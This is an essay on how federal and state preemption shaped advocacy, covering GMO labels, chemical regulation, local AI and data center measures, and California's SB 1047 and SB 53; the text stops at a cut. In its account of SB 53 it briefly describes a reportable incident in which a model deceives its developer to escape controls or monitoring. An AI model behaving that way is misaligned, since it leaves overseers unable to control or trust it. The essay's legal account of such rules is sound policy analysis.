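Daloz (2015), speaking for Vermont, told a House committee that the state's legislators heard from more than a hundred people over two years before they enacted Act 120 on 8 May 2014. From 1 July 2016, the act required makers of packaged food to label products made with genetic engineering. A violation could cost $1,000 a day per product. Food manufacturers sued, claiming that the requirement violated their freedom of speech and that existing federal statutes preempted it. In 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law and dismissed several claims, including the preemption claim.

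Vermont has fewer than 650,000 people, but its GMO labeling law produced something like the California effect. It was the only such law in force, according to *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law* (Gerrard, 2016). Connecticut and Maine had passed label laws that would take effect only once enough nearby states had them too. Even so, General Mills, Campbell Soup and other large manufacturers decided in early 2016 to label their products nationwide. General Mills explained that labeling for one state alone would significantly raise its costs.

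Most of the industry wanted Congress to override the Vermont law without replacing it with anything compulsory. The House passed such a bill in July 2015, with a voluntary federal label. The Senate's version needed 60 votes in March 2016 and got 48. With Vermont's deadline approaching, Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate agriculture committee, agreed on compulsory disclosure instead. The House approved it on 14 July, as National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* (2016) reported, and Obama signed it on 29 July. Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on 2 August, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2016).

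The state's labeling requirement lasted about a month, but it led Congress to make labels mandatory rather than voluntary. Advocates probably could not have won that by working only in Washington.

### What the federal law allowed instead

The federal law lets manufacturers choose between printed text, a symbol and an electronic code that shoppers scan. Advocates objected that the codes are useless to anyone without a smartphone and a signal, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016).

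The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) had two years to write the detailed rules and took about five months longer. Companies did not have to comply until 1 January 2022, so for almost five and a half years after Vermont's law stopped applying, no government in the United States required a label. Getting from a bill to a binding duty took nearly seven years at the federal level, compared with about three and a half in Vermont.

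USDA's rule also covered less than Vermont's law. Vermont exempted processed food if modified ingredients made up no more than 0.9 percent of its weight, while USDA allows up to 5 percent modified material in each ingredient if its presence is accidental or unavoidable. USDA also excluded highly refined foods, such as sugar from modified beets, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Congress let the department audit a company's records and publish the results, but gave it no power to fine violators or recall their products.

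Two clauses of the federal law bar states from requiring more. Under the first, quoted in National Law Review's *President Obama Signs S. 764 Law Preempting Vermont GE Labeling Law*, a state cannot impose a disclosure requirement that is "not identical" to the federal one. The second, reproduced in Harrison and Jackson (2017), forbids states to require that food, including restaurant food, or seed be labeled as genetically engineered. The federal disclosure requirement does not apply to restaurants, so for menus the second clause is in effect a moratorium on state labeling rules with no end date. It also displaced a 2004 Vermont law on seed labels that had caused no national dispute.

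Preemption also weakened demand for new state laws. When Maine's legislature later considered another labelling bill, the Maine Department of Agriculture, Conservation, and Forestry testified neither for nor against it, saying that the 2016 federal law might already achieve the bill's aims.

Evidence since then mostly supports the advocates' complaints. Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use the codes, and in 2017 Deloitte found that about 85 percent of participants had technical trouble with them. USDA responded by adding text messages as an option, but companies could still use a code alone. A coalition of retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA’s Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*. The trial court rejected the text-message option in 2022 but upheld the exclusion of refined foods.

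On 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court went further, rejecting the exclusion of refined foods and telling the trial court to cancel the rules that let companies disclose only through a code or text message. The old rule stays in force until the trial court acts and USDA writes a new one (Haynes Boone, *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes*, 2025). The new rule may still leave out many refined foods, because the appeals court accepted that USDA could set a numerical limit based on what tests can detect (Covington, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA’s Exemption for Highly Refined Foods*, 2025). More than nine years after Vermont's law ended, the advocates had won in court part of what the state had already required, and no state could act in the meantime.

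### Why chemical makers wanted reform

The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the EPA power to restrict chemicals already on the market, but the agency had to prove an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned much of the EPA's 1989 ban on asbestos, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026) argues that this defeat shaped American asbestos policy for decades. The Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the act. One was asbestos, and Congress had ordered the limits on another, PCBs.

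States acted instead. California banned two flame retardants in 2003, and Minnesota banned the plastics chemical bisphenol A from baby bottles in 2009. By the mid-2010s, more than thirty states had laws on particular chemicals. Starting in 2009, the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, called for a new federal law.

Companies wanted a predictable and credible national system, environmental groups wanted more transparency, and unions wanted protection for workers, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), written by a lawyer who has worked for industry. Preemption was the hardest question. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supported a compromise, reported that some people wanted no preemption and some in industry wanted federal law to replace state law across the whole field as soon as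 it passed (EDF 2015). The final bill passed the House by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016 and the Senate by voice vote in June.

### The preemption terms, clause by clause

The reform kept every restriction states had placed on specific chemicals before 22 April 2016. It also allows any action a state takes, now or later, under a law in effect on 31 August 2003. The second provision protects California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) calls these provisions "a critical part of the compromise".

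Whether federal law preempts a newer state restriction depends on what the EPA has done about the same chemical. The table follows a chemical the EPA has designated as high priority.

| Stage | New state restriction | State restriction adopted after April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation | Allowed | Stands |
| During the evaluation | Barred without a waiver | Stands |
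| The EPA finds an unreasonable risk and is writing a rule | Allowed | Stands |
| The EPA's rule takes effect | Barred without a waiver | Displaced |
| The EPA finds no unreasonable risk | Barred without a waiver | Displaced |

The bar covers only the uses and risks that the EPA considered. If the agency evaluates a solvent in paint stripper but not in glue, a state can still ban the solvent in glue. Unlike with food, states can also still require companies to report, monitor or disclose chemicals where federal law doesn't already require the same information. State air, water and waste laws mostly survive too, as do lawsuits by injured people.

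The ban on new state limits during an evaluation was the most disputed provision, and people on both sides called it the pause. It begins when the EPA defines the scope of its evaluation and ends when the agency publishes the result or misses its deadline. EDF's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) puts the maximum length at 2.5 to 3.5 years. The pause does not apply to the first ten chemicals the EPA chose or to those it evaluates at a manufacturer's request.

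The pause ends at the deadline, so a slow agency cannot hold states back indefinitely. For example, the EPA published the scopes for a group of chemicals in August 2020, and by mid-2026 it had not issued a draft evaluation for seven of them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The deadlines for those seven passed by 2023, so states have been free to restrict them for about three years.

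During the pause, the EPA must grant a state's request for a waiver if the restriction does not unduly burden interstate commerce, does not violate federal law, and is based on a concern found in peer-reviewed science. A state can also qualify by having enacted or proposed its restriction early enough. The statute gives the agency 110 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the waiver takes effect automatically, and nobody can challenge that approval in court. Such a waiver lasts only until the EPA publishes its evaluation.

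After a final federal decision on a chemical, the EPA may grant a state a waiver but does not have to. The state must show compelling conditions and good scientific evidence, and its application is not approved automatically if the EPA decides late. Any state can apply, unlike under the Clean Air Act, but as the laws are written, this waiver is harder to get than California's waiver for car rules.

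The two 2016 laws also differ in when preemption starts. The food labeling law ended Vermont's labeling requirement the day Obama signed it, years before any federal requirement took effect. The chemicals law preempts a state restriction only when a federal decision on that chemical takes effect. In the similar bargain over AI that Congress considered in 2026, the date preemption would start deserves as much attention as the list of state laws the bill would displace.

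### Ten chemicals in ten years

By mid-2026 the EPA had issued final restrictions on ten chemicals under the reformed law, compared with five in the forty years before the reform. Five of the ten were long-lived toxic chemicals that Congress had told the EPA to handle quickly, and it restricted them in January 2021. The other five were asbestos and four solvents, which it restricted in 2024 after full evaluations.

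Several of these rules have been struck down or are being reconsidered. On 15 September 2026, an appeals court vacated the rule on the solvent methylene chloride, and the finding of risk behind it, because it judged the EPA's analysis arbitrary (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). That should also lift the preemption that came with the rule. In May, another appeals court had sent back the rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the EPA had not justified leaving some exposures unregulated. The agency is reconsidering its rules on two more solvents. As of mid-2026 it also still had to propose rules on fourteen other chemicals, and Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, noted that the current administration had not yet proposed or finished any new restrictions.

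The EPA has finished so little of its work that it has displaced few state laws. Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* (2017) predicted "complicated but limited" preemption, expecting the agency to study perhaps twenty chemicals at a time out of thousands. Washington State passed a broad law on chemicals in consumer products in 2019, after both cut-off dates. In November 2026 the state was taking comments on draft decisions for 15 product categories (Bergeson 2026, *Comments on Washington’s Draft Regulatory Determinations for 15 Product Categories Are Due*).

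### Why the two deals differed

The number of states with their own laws helps explain how much state law Congress left standing. It does not explain why Congress acted, since one small state, Vermont, was enough to bring on the federal label law. Members from more than thirty states had chemical laws to protect. One of them was Barbara Boxer of California, the senior Democrat on the responsible Senate committee, who had called an early draft worse than the existing law and backed the bill only after winning changes. Vermont's label law had three dependable defenders in Congress, the state's two senators and its one representative, who all voted against the federal replacement.

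Advocates' place in the negotiations supports the same conclusion. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with senators on the chemicals bill for years. In the food label talks, the best-placed group on the advocates' side was the Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses. It backed the deal, and the law lets certified organic producers advertise their food as free of genetic modification. The consumer groups that had campaigned for Vermont's label were mostly outside the talks. But a place in negotiations may be more a sign of bargaining power than a source of it. Opponents of a voluntary label had enough power to block the Senate bill in March 2016, but lost that power when Stabenow and other Democrats from farming states accepted a compromise.

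Federal expertise also mattered. The Food and Drug Administration, the agency that knew the most about food safety, saw no reason for special rules on genetically modified food that did not differ materially from other food, as JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond* describes. Congress therefore amended a farm marketing statute and put USDA in charge of labeling. The EPA, by contrast, already employed toxicologists and had spent decades trying to restrict chemicals under a law that made it nearly impossible.

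One reason for this is that the evidence of harm differed. Asbestos had killed many thousands of Americans, while the National Academies of Sciences concluded in May 2016 that genetically modified crops were no riskier to eat than others. Label campaigners could therefore argue for a right to know, but not easily for a stronger safety regulator. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but the evidence of harm probably mattered most for how strong the federal agency became, and the number of states involved probably mattered most for what they could keep.

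### Advocates on the two bargains

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont opposed the federal label law until it passed. The Center for Food Safety, which had campaigned for state labels, called the law a sham and later helped bring the lawsuit over USDA's rule. Stabenow defended it as the first mandatory national disclosure and said it would reach shoppers in all fifty states. She was right about its reach, but large manufacturers were already printing Vermont's required wording on packages nationwide when Congress ended the state's requirement.

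Opinion on the chemicals law was more divided. The Environmental Working Group considered it too weak, and several state attorneys general had objected to the pause. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that states could still act on most chemicals and could easily get waivers when they faced a pause. Ten years later, even groups to the left of the Environmental Defense Fund were defending the law. Clean Water Action's *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby!* urges supporters to defend it partly because it lets states go further than the federal government. Environmental groups called a draft revision that Senate Republicans released in February 2026 "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*).

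That draft was possible partly because the 2016 law set an expiry date for the EPA's fees but not for preemption. The EPA could charge companies up to a quarter of the programme's costs or $25 million a year, whichever was lower, for only ten years. As the fees approached their expiry on 30 September 2026, the EPA's supporters needed a new bill, so industry could ask for other changes in return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected at most a renewal of the fees before the new Congress arrives. If the preemption clauses had expired after ten years instead, industry would have needed the new law.

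## Cities and counties: smoking, facial recognition, hiring software and data centers

Vermont pushed Congress into requiring a national food label. The United States also has about 3,000 counties and more than 19,000 cities, towns and villages, and most are easier for a small group to lobby than a state legislature. The history of smoking bans gives fairly good evidence on whether a local win leads to a law at the next level up. AI campaigners have since sought local rules on police surveillance, hiring software and data centers.

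### When local smoking bans moved states

In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), the political scientists Shipan and Volden tracked antismoking laws from 1975 to 2000 in all fifty states and in the 663 cities and towns with more than 50,000 people. About half of those cities adopted some control on smoking in that time. The study covered limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs, a practice that made it easier for children to buy them. For each year in which a state still lacked one of these laws, Shipan and Volden calculated the share of its residents already covered by a local version, then tested whether a larger share made a state law more or less likely.

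Local laws might spur a state to act, because legislators could see that restaurants survived and because owners in regulated cities wanted competitors in the next town to face the same rule. Local laws might instead reduce pressure on the state, because the people who cared most had already won locally. Shipan and Volden call the first the snowball effect and the second the pressure valve effect.

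Across all states together, local laws made no clear difference. The pattern appeared only when Shipan and Volden accounted for how professional each legislature was, using an index from 0 to 1 based on members' pay, session length and staff size. In their model, the effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law is −4.54 + 14.03 × the index, which equals zero at about 0.32. In just over half the states, the legislature scored low enough that local laws relieved pressure for a state law more than they spurred one. In about a third, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Local laws clearly made a state law more likely only in the few remaining states.

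In states where legislators drew no salary, the chance that the state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year was 4 percent when there were no local laws and almost zero when half the population lived under one. In states with the best-paid legislatures, the same increase in local coverage raised the chance from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent.

Where statewide health groups were strong, local laws could also make a state law more likely instead of less likely, but the evidence was solid only for cigarette sales. When local sales laws reached another tenth of the population, the odds of a state law fell by 56 percent where health groups were weak and rose by about 16 percent where they ranked among the ten most influential lobbies. That ranking comes from a single year, 1994, and all of these results are correlations from one policy field. Still, it is sensible to conclude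 that a purely local campaign suits a state with a professional legislature, and that campaigners elsewhere should keep lobbying state lawmakers after they win in the cities. This favors local AI campaigns in California and New York, which both have highly professional legislatures.

States could also respond by forbidding cities from passing stricter rules. Tobacco companies had more influence in state capitols than in city halls and often asked for these laws. Shipan and Volden set the laws aside because too few states had passed them to analyze separately. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later counted nineteen states that barred stricter local rules on indoor smoking in at least one kind of place at the end of 2004, and twelve at the end of 2009. Some states therefore gave cities their power back, but local campaigns there could achieve little in the years before that.

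*Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter-school advocates, describes groups that also move downward, turning to local lawmakers new to the issue after making no headway with state ones. Advocates preferred lawmakers who shared their views, but most were also drawn to any venue already working on the subject. Existing activity can be a poor guide for AI safety advocates, because no local body has authority over frontier developers comparable to what local school boards have over schools in many states.

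### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition software, the first such ban in a major American city. The ordinance also required departments to get the Board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. It took effect that summer, about half a year after Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced it in January. Every state and federal law in the earlier cases took far longer.

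The Board could move quickly because it was giving orders to the city's own staff. The ordinance did not apply to shops, landlords or federal officers at the airport, and the companies that made the software could keep selling it to everyone else.

Later changes weakened the ordinance. The Board amended it before the end of 2019 because, read strictly, it outlawed city-issued iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face. Staff may now have such devices if the city needs them for reasons other than facial recognition. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had placed on the ballot. It lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they send the Board a policy for approval, and it loosens the rules on cameras and drones. It left the facial recognition ban in place but removed some of the oversight that went with it, and opponents feared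 the new cameras would bring the technology back.

Police also found a way around the ban. MacMillan (2024) reported in a Washington Post investigation, *These cities bar facial recognition. Police still found ways to access it*, that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times since 2019. Officers in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, did so more often. A city can control its own departments fairly well but has no power over police in the next county.

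The ban spread to Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, in 2019 and to Boston in 2020. Massachusetts then limited police facial recognition searches statewide, and Maine adopted a stricter state law in 2021, after its largest city, Portland, had banned the technology. Maine has a part-time legislature, so Shipan and Volden's first result would predict that Portland's ban made a state law less likely. Their second result fits better, since the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned hard for the bill. California did less than either state. It barred facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020, then let the rule expire.

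### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City went further than San Francisco by regulating private companies. Its Local Law 144 lets employers use software that scores or ranks job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones.

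The audit centres on an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose ratio is 0.4 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish.

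Employers can also avoid the law easily. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, wrote rules under which the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else can conclude that the law does not apply.

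For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. This doesn't establish a compliance rate of 5 percent, because outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool the law covers. Even if only half of the 391 did, fewer than one in ten of that half would have published an audit.

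For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the new audit business. They concluded that the law did not clearly define what counts as an auditor or a covered tool, and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined the city department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and staff at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

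Local Law 144 was also slow for a city law. A council member introduced the bill in February 2020, the Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, almost three and a half years after introduction. Vermont's food label took about as long.

Some of these problems would be smaller with frontier developers. New York has many thousands of employers and no list of those that use hiring software. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, they announce their models, and journalists notice when one fails to publish a document that its rivals have published. But who decides whether a law applies would matter just as much. A definition based on computing power and revenue gives a company much less room to exempt itself than one based on how heavily a recruiter relies on a score.

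### The data center votes of 2026

Local governments have intervened in AI most through decisions about land. Data centers need sites, electricity and often a great deal of water, and towns have some say over all three. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars by July 2026.

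On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centers, and reports of the results differ. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer the morning after the vote, said more than 30 restrictions had passed. A subheading on *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) gave the number as 41. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counted 45 measures on the ballot and reported that the restricting side had already won 33.

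The most careful count comes from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 ballot measures. Voters decided 40 of them against data centers, passing 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals in favour of data centers.

| Outcome on 3 November | Measures | Of which advisory only |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition | 27 | 2 |
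| Voters rejected a proposal favourable to data centers | 13 | 7 |
| Voters rejected a restriction | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 9 |

The figure of 33 comes from the election-night tracker in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). It sorted every question by which side won, whatever the wording, so a defeated rezoning counted the same as an approved ban. Hashim's figure probably mixed the two in the same way. The firm's list of questions was also slightly longer than Ballotpedia's, which is why Redbud's total is 45.

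The 27 approved measures include five full bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio towns, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Campaigners had proposed a statewide ban at the same threshold, according to the lobbying firm MultiState.

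Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, chose a different method. Its Issue 28 amends the city charter so that voters must approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents wrote it to stop a proposed campus of at least six server warehouses, but it applies to any large project, and opponents warned that it would hinder other growth (Geniusz, 2026, *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent large developments*). Twenty megawatts would power perhaps 10,000 recent AI chips and their cooling, which is enough for a good deal of ordinary commercial work but far below what developers now use to train their largest models.

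The Janesville measure, in Wisconsin, applies only to a former General Motors plant that has been vacant for two decades. The city must now hold a referendum on any plan there worth more than $450 million. Nearly 63 percent of voters approved the measure, although the data center proposal that prompted the campaign had already collapsed. Business groups argued that the rule would deter investors from a site that already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. They had earlier sued Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, where about two-thirds of voters in April voted for a say over development incentives. Oracle's $15 billion data center campus there was still under construction in November.

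Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception. According to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), about 75 percent of voters there opposed an extra review for large industrial projects.

These voters were mostly not voting on AI safety. Newsweek's report lists water, electricity, noise and land as their concerns, and Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that also campaigns for federal AI rules, told Schulz that people were angry that they learned of projects too late. In a poll cited by Isabel Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and the measures themselves. Hashim's reading is the better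 one, because people often tell pollsters that many issues are crucial.

Maine's three local moratoriums followed Governor Janet Mills's veto of a statewide moratorium that the legislature had passed. After the veto, data center opponents across the country turned to local ballots, according to MultiState. The charter-school survey describes the same shift from state to local advocacy. It is uncertain whether this shift will make a state law more likely, because the governor was the obstacle in Maine, and Shipan and Volden's model does not distinguish a governor's veto from a legislature's inaction.

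### What local governments cannot do

A state can usually overrule its cities and counties, as Washington did with Spokane's air board. Many state constitutions protect some local self-government, known as home rule, but courts often let state law prevail where the two conflict. In November 2014, about 59 percent of voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban on hydraulic fracturing inside the city. In May 2015 the Texas legislature passed a law taking most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban in June, about seven months after the vote.

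A state that wants data centers could do the same to the Ohio and Maine measures. For now, politics in some places favors limits on data centers. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new ones.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks, also preempts local rules that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The preemption covers any such rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025, almost nine months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, so a city could not have avoided it by acting while the legislature debated. It applies even if the local rule demands no more than the state does.

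No Californian city had such a rule, so advocates lost no existing rule. They did lose the option of seeking one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and the Board of Supervisors had shown it could legislate on AI in half a year. The clause leaves other local powers alone. A Californian city can still refuse planning permission for a data center, set rates if it owns the electric utility, or pass a law on hiring software, since bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk. It can also stop its own departments from using a product, as San Francisco did. It is less clear whether a city could refuse to buy from any developer without a good safety framework, because a company could argue that this amounts to regulation.

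Cities in other states may have more legal authority, but few ways to use it on AI safety. A planning board can ask about generators, water and noise, but it has no staff who could judge whether a model might help someone make a pathogen. A court would probably strike down a building permit that depended on such a judgment, because zoning law governs land use. The company that builds a data center is also often not the one that trains models in it. Local governments can therefore regulate the construction of data centers, but not how developers test the models they build there.

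### Whether data centers simply move

The main objection to the local campaigns is that a rejected project goes somewhere else. Newton notes in his column that AI companies can put data centers in other states, in other countries or even in space. The move can also be very short. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted 7–0 in August 2025 against Project Blue, a data center linked to Amazon, but the project went ahead through county channels and a state utility approval, according to State of AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes builders moving between towns, counties and states in search of weaker rules. Like advocates, these companies are shopping for a favorable venue.

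The objection matters little to a resident worried about noise or a well running dry, who only wants the project gone. It matters a great deal to someone who wants fewer or slower AI systems. Part of the reply is that moving is expensive. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, a new connection to the grid can take years, and a builder that loses a site has to start again. Each additional ban also leaves fewer places to go. Hashim reports that on the morning after the election Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of planned US data center expansion. If that proved right, moving within the country would become slow as well as expensive. But the estimate reflects more than the actions of a few dozen towns. Hashim connects it with the election of Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas, who can act across a whole state.

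The AI Now Institute responds by proposing additional federal rules to limit this kind of shopping, since Congress can coordinate what towns and states do separately. Hashim thinks a federal moratorium on data centers is conceivable now that Democrats have won both chambers. Developers could still train models in data centers abroad, where American zoning boards have no authority, but they would have to obey any American law that imposes duties on the company itself or on the release of its models in the United States.

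## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

City governments have almost no say over how developers test AI models, but states can impose duties on developers. California's legislature passed two bills to do so, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, the milder SB 53, a year later. SB 53 became the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

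### SB 1047 and its opponents

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. No developer had announced a model trained with that much computation when the bill was introduced.

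Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, be able to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model.

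The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules, and the original version allowed a suit before any harm occurred. It also required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. In August 2024 an Assembly committee removed the agency and the perjury clause, and limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

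The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Critics objected to the new liability, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Many researchers also feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download if they could be held liable for what others did with modified copies.

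Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called its concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Federal legislators rarely intervene in a state bill. The letter looks like the defensive venue shopping that Pralle describes, although two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, still defend their position.

### The veto and the expert report

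Both chambers passed SB 1047 by about three to one. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill held a model doing basic tasks to the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wanted rules based on evidence of what the systems could do.

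The governor's complaint about size looks weak in hindsight, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on fewer companies. The lobbying against SB 1047 probably mattered more than he admitted in his veto message. The governor was the obstacle, as in Maine's dispute over data centers, and California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

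Newsom asked three experts to advise on what should come next: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, but the state would make them publish what they do and would give outsiders ways to check it. The report takes no position on any bill.

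The group's main proposed checks on developers were whistleblower protection, testing by independent evaluators and a system for reporting accidents. It wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models, since a company can otherwise threaten to sue them or close their accounts. It considered computing power the best low-cost measure for deciding which models to cover, preferably alongside other measures, and advised against thresholds based on developer size.

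SB 53 adopted the group's recommendations on publication, whistleblower protection and accident reports. It also requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, as the group had suggested for thresholds. It left out the proposed legal protection for outside researchers and did not follow the advice on company size.

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue could therefore train a very powerful model without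 publishing a safety framework.

The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what precautions it takes when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year (Brookings, *What is California’s AI safety law*) and may redact trade secrets and security details (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Anthropic and a few others already published similar documents (Lawfare). The main change is that a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. The company still chooses the precautions, and no model has to meet a state standard before release.

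| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional; the company says whether it used outside evaluators |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
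| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident. The first two are death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury resulting from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

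Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The San Francisco Public Press criticised the definition of covered employees because it excludes thousands of other staff, freelancers and board members.

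Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law treats a developer as large. Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model trained with $200 million of computing power could have reached $20 million.

### What the legislature cut

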